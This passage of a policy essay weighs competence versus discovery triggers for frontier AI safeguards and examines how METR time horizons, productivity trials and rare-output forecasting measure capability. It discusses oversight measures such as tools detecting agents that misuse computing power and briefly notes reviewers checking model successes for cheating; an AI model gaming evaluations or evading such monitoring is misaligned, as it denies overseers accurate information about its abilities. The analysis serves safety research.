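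On these guesses, the pace of AI progress doubles somewhere between the first two levels, while the models still resemble ordinary engineers. This strongly supports a competence trigger for AI research. Greenblatt expects more than a year between 3x AIs and very generally superhuman ones. If safeguards took nine months, a trigger at the first level would therefore leave more than three months to spare before the last level, but perhaps none before the levels in between.

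His later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reports that models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check, but that their judgment was improving much more slowly. He thinks that at the current rate, models are at least several years from matching a top expert's research taste, but also that much AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few new ideas.

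Whether competence comes first also depends on how much reliability the trigger requires. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time on easily checked software jobs that take people years, but would reach 90% reliability only on jobs that take hours or days. The gap might be smaller, with a model able to do month-long jobs at 50% reliability and day-long jobs at 90%. Since a month has about 20 working days, the length of job it can do at 90% would have to double 4.3 times to reach a month. At one doubling every three and a half months, that takes about 15 months. Requiring 90% reliability would therefore turn the three months of slack in the original example into a 12-month shortfall, nearly as bad as waiting for a discovery.

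The remaining premise may assume too short a lead time, in which case even the competence trigger would come too late. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. With a 24-month lead time, a competence trigger at month 0 leaves 12 − 0 − 24 = −12 months of slack.

Some safeguards are much faster. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within days of the first tests. In the same example, a filter that took one month to deploy would have 11 months of slack, so it makes little sense to use a single lead time for every safeguard tied to a threshold. Karnofsky would reserve thresholds for safeguards that are costly or need long preparation, since a company can adopt cheap, quick ones as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. Protecting a model's weights from a state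 is slow enough for the premise to hold.

A company can also gain time by pausing. This postpones the harm if only its own models could cause it, but not if a competitor is a few months behind.

Faster AI progress has the opposite effect. If the pace doubles after the trigger fires, progress expected to take 12 months takes six, and the competence trigger's slack falls from 3 months to −3 unless AI speeds up the safeguard work too. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to leave room for progress with a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computation. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months, or 4.9 if progress is twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large it should be.

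The pace could rise much further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. Erdil and Barnett think this unlikely, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of either limits output however much there is of the other. If the same figure held for AI research, with labour and computing power equally important, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research only about five times as fast. Such a limit would prevent a runaway explosion but could still reduce a year's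 warning to a few months.

### The case for discovery triggers

Supporters of a later trigger can argue from three different premises:

- Existing defences already cover known methods.
- The worst harms would come from something new.
- Early safeguards are costly and may discredit the policy.

Defences improve against familiar threats. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early incidents could lead banks to invest in better detection before losses became too large. Defenders have had no such practice with a new kind of attack, and the Frontier Model Forum lists attacks that "bypass current defenses" among the main things cyber evaluations test for.

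Defences can depend on attackers being rare. Suppose 10,000 people know how to make a certain weapon and one in a million would try. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gives the same ability to ten million people, the expected number rises to ten, even though the weapon is the same. A defence that stops 90% of attempts would probably never face one in the first case, but would fail about once in the second. Learning from early incidents also works much better for fraud than for pandemics, because the first pandemic could be catastrophic.

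The worst harms would plausibly be new, but that doesn't mean the trigger should wait for a discovery. Someone still has to build and use a novel weapon, so such harm usually requires both discovery and routine competence. In the last row of the earlier table, where both are necessary and competence comes first, a discovery trigger leaves three months of slack with a nine-month lead time.

But safeguards against novel weapons would probably take longer than nine months. Karnofsky thinks they might have to withstand state-backed attempts to steal the model or get around its restrictions. If these safeguards took 24 months, a discovery trigger would come 12 months too late (30 − 18 − 24 = −12), while a competence trigger would leave 6 months to spare. A discovery trigger may therefore be least suitable for the most dangerous discoveries, because they require the safeguards that take longest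 to build.

I think the best argument against acting too early is the burden safeguards impose. Filters block legitimate research, and security work takes staff away from other projects. Anthropic has already abandoned one early trigger, for self-replication, because it decided that the ability did not justify the safeguards. A policy that repeatedly requires such measures for harmless models will lose support inside and outside the company.

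Applying safeguards as a precaution can also weaken a company's case for wider action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that when the company did this, its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act.

Still, expensive safeguards can be worth starting early. Suppose safeguards cost society $1 billion a month in lost benefits and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. They are worth having once the chance of that catastrophe without them exceeds 0.1% a month. No one can estimate such a small probability reliably, so a company could easily wait too long while believing its delay was proportionate. If expense is the main worry, starting with cheaper measures is better than waiting.

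### Staged thresholds

A staged policy attaches different measures to different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of two thresholds that many companies already use. The first is a capability threshold, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology", which is a competence trigger. A model that crosses it gets closer assessment and perhaps stronger basic protection. The model must then meet the second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which requires safeguards that make it safe enough to release or train further.

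The Forum hopes that checking safeguards before release will keep companies from investing in them too early or putting them in place too late. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release instead of exposing the public to the risk. However, a check before release doesn't protect against harm during development, such as the July incident at OpenAI.

Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds specifically for autonomous AI research, based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants:

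| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer reaches it | Losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power or human help |
| What should be in place by then | Staff understand how the company trains and tests its models, and tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | The company rapidly tells its government about new catastrophic risks and can protect its software from very well-resourced thieves |

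Threshold One is a competence trigger. If agents make each employee *m* times as productive, removing the agents would reduce output to 1/*m* of its current level. Laying off half the staff would reduce it to about 1/2. The company therefore crosses the threshold once *m* exceeds 2, because losing the agents would then reduce output more than the layoffs would.

The median estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was a 100% productivity gain, which makes *m* exactly 2. If that estimate was right, Anthropic was on the edge of Threshold One about nine months before it declared in November that its own research threshold had been met. That would have been enough time for the safeguards in the hypothetical example. Such estimates are unreliable, but the comparison shows that a trigger based on researchers' productivity can fire much earlier than one based on overall AI progress.

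Threshold Two is much harder to use as a trigger. If catastrophe could follow within a year and the security work takes two, a company that starts at Threshold Two will be at least a year late. To finish by Threshold Two, it would have to start two years before reaching it. Clymer and colleagues therefore call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and want developers to begin preparing immediately. They accept that no one may ever reach Threshold Two, so some of this work could be unnecessary.

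Staging can also split the lead time for a single safeguard. In the original example, a company could start eight months of preparation when competence appears at month 0, then wait for a second trigger before spending the last month switching the safeguard on. The second trigger could fire as late as month 11 without leaving a gap. If the second trigger were the discovery at month 18, it would fire after the harm was already possible, and the safeguard would be seven months late.

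Anthropic's current policy says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for AI research, with less demanding safeguards. Anthropic has not added any to replace the junior-researcher threshold it removed in February 2026. A new threshold at a similar level of competence could restore the lost warning time, but only if Anthropic found a clearer way to measure that competence.

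## Which capability can be measured in advance

Testers can measure competence by giving a model and a group of people the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, METR's time horizon.

### The time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task. Programs score the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

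*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it would complete 99% only of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. This is a gap for safety policies, since a competence trigger is supposed to depend on reliability. Even the 80% figure is sensitive to the choice of curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

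A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, and repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third.

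Time horizons have grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

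A trend like this can give useful warning, though not precise dates. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra was near the top of her range, within a factor of two of her median. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

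The rate of growth is also more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size would make a trigger based on the horizon fire more than four months early or late.

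A steady doubling of time horizons doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

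### From test tasks to real jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The people who set the baselines are new to the project, so an employee who knew it well would probably be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of that employee's work.

Software results are also weak evidence of how well a model does other kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A company couldn't infer from a software horizon that a model was competent to guide a novice through laboratory work.

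The gap is large even within AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would make the delay longer. A trigger set on benchmark tasks could therefore give useful early warning of competence at real jobs, if the company accepts that it might fire more than a year early.

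The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to a researcher's whole job than tests that a program can score, but they need human graders, which makes them slower and more expensive.

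### When models pass every test

A test is saturated when the best models pass almost all of it, so it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers then usually write harder versions or find new tasks. But models may approach a threshold before the harder test is ready.

Opus 4.6 came close to saturating METR's suite in February 2026. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that interval to the top, which is longer than the nine months needed to prepare safeguards in the earlier hypothetical example.

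METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured these times for only five of 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence of reliability. If a model passes all of *k* independent tasks, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is at least 0.05^(1/*k*). For 31 tasks, that is 91%. Testers would need to see the model pass about 300 tasks in a row to establish a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence.

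Setting human baselines for 300 long tasks would be expensive. If each task takes a person a month, or 160 working hours, and METR pays three people $100 an hour each to complete it, one task would cost $48,000 and 300 would cost $14.4 million, not including the cost of testing models. The baseline cost would roughly double each time the horizon doubled.

When a model saturates a test, its score no longer shows how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure, which undermines any conclusion that the model is below a threshold. Anthropic had to rely on staff impressions for Opus 4.6 for this reason. A company could agree in advance to treat a saturated test as a crossed threshold until it had a harder test. This would sometimes impose safeguards too early, but it would also give the company a strong reason to have the next test ready.

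### Felt speed and measured speed

Controlled trials measure uplift more directly than task suites do. In a 2025 trial, METR timed experienced open-source developers on tasks with and without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley notes in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

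That result is now history, since the tools have improved enormously. METR (2026) published a follow-up in February, using the tools of late 2025:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in task time means working about 1.22 times as fast. Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, perhaps by much more than it measured. Many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, so the trial tended to lose the people and tasks for which AI helped most.

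This problem gets worse as models improve. A trial needs a control group, and people become less willing to join one as the tool becomes more valuable. The problem is especially awkward for thresholds that compare a model with the tools of 2021 or 2023. Comparing the new model with last year's would probably attract more volunteers, but it would measure only one year's improvement. The company would have to combine several trials to estimate the total uplift, and their errors would accumulate.

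Surveys don't need a control group, but they again rely on people's own sense of their speed, which may be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast, while their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. They also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3 times by March 2025, around when the tools that slowed developers down in the trial were in use.

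The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed. OpenAI's High threshold for AI research and Clymer and colleagues' Threshold One both depend on researchers' productivity. A company that used a staff survey to apply either threshold could easily misjudge productivity by enough to change the decision.

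### Why tests miss rare discoveries

Task suites are much less informative about discovery. Testers can't time experts on something no expert has done, and past trends may be a poor guide, as the sudden wave of mathematical results in 2026 showed.

A company's tests can also miss a discovery that its model is almost certain to make after release, because users run the model far more often than testers do. As before, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success in each run. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000. A test of 300 runs would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time. If users then made 100,000 runs, that chance would be 99.995%, and the average number of successes would be ten.

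A failed test doesn't rule out much, either. Zero successes in 300 runs shows, at 95% confidence, only that *p* is below about 1%. That is consistent with a *p* just under 1%, which would give users almost a thousand successes in 100,000 runs, and with a *p* of one in ten million, which would probably give them none.

To be confident that users had no more than a 5% chance of making the discovery in 100,000 runs, the company would have to show that *p* was below about one in two million, which would take about 5.8 million runs without a success. At $100 per run, the low end of the estimated cost of one of OpenAI's attempts at an open mathematical problem, the test would cost about $580 million. By contrast, 300 successful runs are enough to establish 99% reliability, which is close to what a competence trigger requires.

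The formula assumes that runs are independent, but real runs often aren't. For example, a model may always solve one problem in 10,000 and never solve the others. In that case, 100,000 attempts at a single problem would probably all fail, but 100,000 attempts at different problems would almost certainly include a success. Testers who repeat a few problems many times could therefore badly underestimate what a large and varied group of users would find.

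### Extrapolating from a small sample

Testers can sometimes forecast events they have never seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to do this for harmful outputs. Language models assign a probability to any text they might write, so testers can calculate the chance of a specified output without waiting for it to appear. They do this for a sample of requests, then use the highest probabilities to estimate how likely the output is to appear over many more requests.

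For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the harmful output, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by about a third again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The most dangerous of a million requests would then have about a 6.5% chance of producing the output.

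In experiments on particular keywords, the method effectively predicted how often high-risk requests would occur, even when the test sample contained none. The results depended heavily on the statistical assumption, and a log-normal model, which assumes the logarithms follow a bell curve, gave extreme underestimates.

Little of this applies to discoveries. To calculate a probability, testers have to specify the output, and nobody can specify a discovery before someone has made it. A proof or a training method can also be written in countless ways, so the chance of any exact text is tiny even for a model that reliably finds the idea. The method might work for rediscoveries, if testers could identify a short key step in a known solution and calculate how likely the model was to write it. But this would only forecast how the same model behaves with more users, and a company also needs to know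 about its next model.

### Three possible tests for discovery

Testers can still look for the abilities that discovery requires. Three designs seem worth considering:

| Test | Risk of leaked answers | Cost | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinventing a result withheld from training | High, and higher for each later model | Thousands of dollars per attempt if the model must train other models | A program can compare scores, but people must check for copying |
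| Predicting which experiments will work | Low if the results are unpublished | Low if researchers have already run the experiments | The recorded results |
| Blind grading of ideas | No answer to leak, but a model may present published ideas as its own | Many hours of scarce experts' time | Experts, who may disagree |

Reinvention, in which a model is asked to rediscover a known result, is the most direct design. Epoch AI used it to test machine-learning research. But the question itself gives the model a hint, because the testers chose it knowing that it has a good answer. The test also goes out of date as soon as a new model has been trained on the paper that reports the result. Withholding the result from later models would mean removing every article, discussion and piece of code that mentions it from their training data. A company could use its own unpublished methods instead, but outsiders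 would find the test scores hard to check.

Testers can run only a few such tests, so failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. If a model failed to reinvent any of 20 withheld results, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate was below 14%.

Testing whether a model can predict experimental results gives much more data. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the standard error on a score near 50% is only 1.6 percentage points, so testers could see a model improve gradually. They would have to compare its score with a simple baseline, since a model that always answered "yes" would score 70% if 70% of the experiments had worked.

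The skill is also clearly relevant to discovery. Suppose one idea in 100 works and a team can test only 20. If the team chooses at random, it has an 18% chance of finding at least one that works. If a model first discards 80% of the bad ideas without losing any good ones, the chance rises to 63%. However, somebody still has to come up with the good idea, and a competent forecaster might reject the ideas that lead to the most important discoveries.

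Blind grading would test that missing part. Experts would score proposals by models and people without knowing who wrote them, which would remove the bias that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers may have had. The model's style might give it away, so testers would have to rewrite every proposal in a similar style. A harder problem is that experts can judge only whether an idea looks promising. Anthropic's biology graders disagreed even about how much help a model gave, and a new conceptual frame may look wrong to anyone trained in the old one.

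Prediction is probably the best early warning of the three, because it takes few resources and can show gradual improvement. Reinvention would be more convincing evidence that a model had crossed a discovery threshold. No practical version of any of the three could show that a model was incapable of a rare discovery.

### Anthropic's abandoned buffer

To set the sixfold buffer in its first policy correctly, Anthropic had to predict how much more capable a model would become with six times as much effective computing power.

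In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer, admitting that evaluation science could not yet show how large it should be. The company then required only informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also raised the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

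For competence, a sixfold increase can now be roughly converted into growth in the time horizon. At ninefold yearly growth, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 6.6-fold in that time. Under the two-month limit proposed on LessWrong, counted as 330 working hours, the company would therefore have to act when the horizon reaches about 50 hours. Astra's horizon was already close to that in November.

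But measurement error could be larger than the buffer. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the bottom, so a model that appeared to be outside a 6.6-fold margin might have used it up. Rate triggers are no easier to predict. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices. In July 2026 Anthropic conceded that its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

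There isn't even a rough conversion for discovery. Suppose a sixfold increase in effective computing power raised the chance of a particular discovery from one in a million to one in a thousand per run. A 300-run test of the stronger model would still find nothing 74% of the time. Yet if users made 100,000 runs, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 100. A company that wanted a buffer before dangerous discoveries would have to base it on something it could measure sooner, such as how well the model predicts the results of experiments or does the work that turns an idea into a result.
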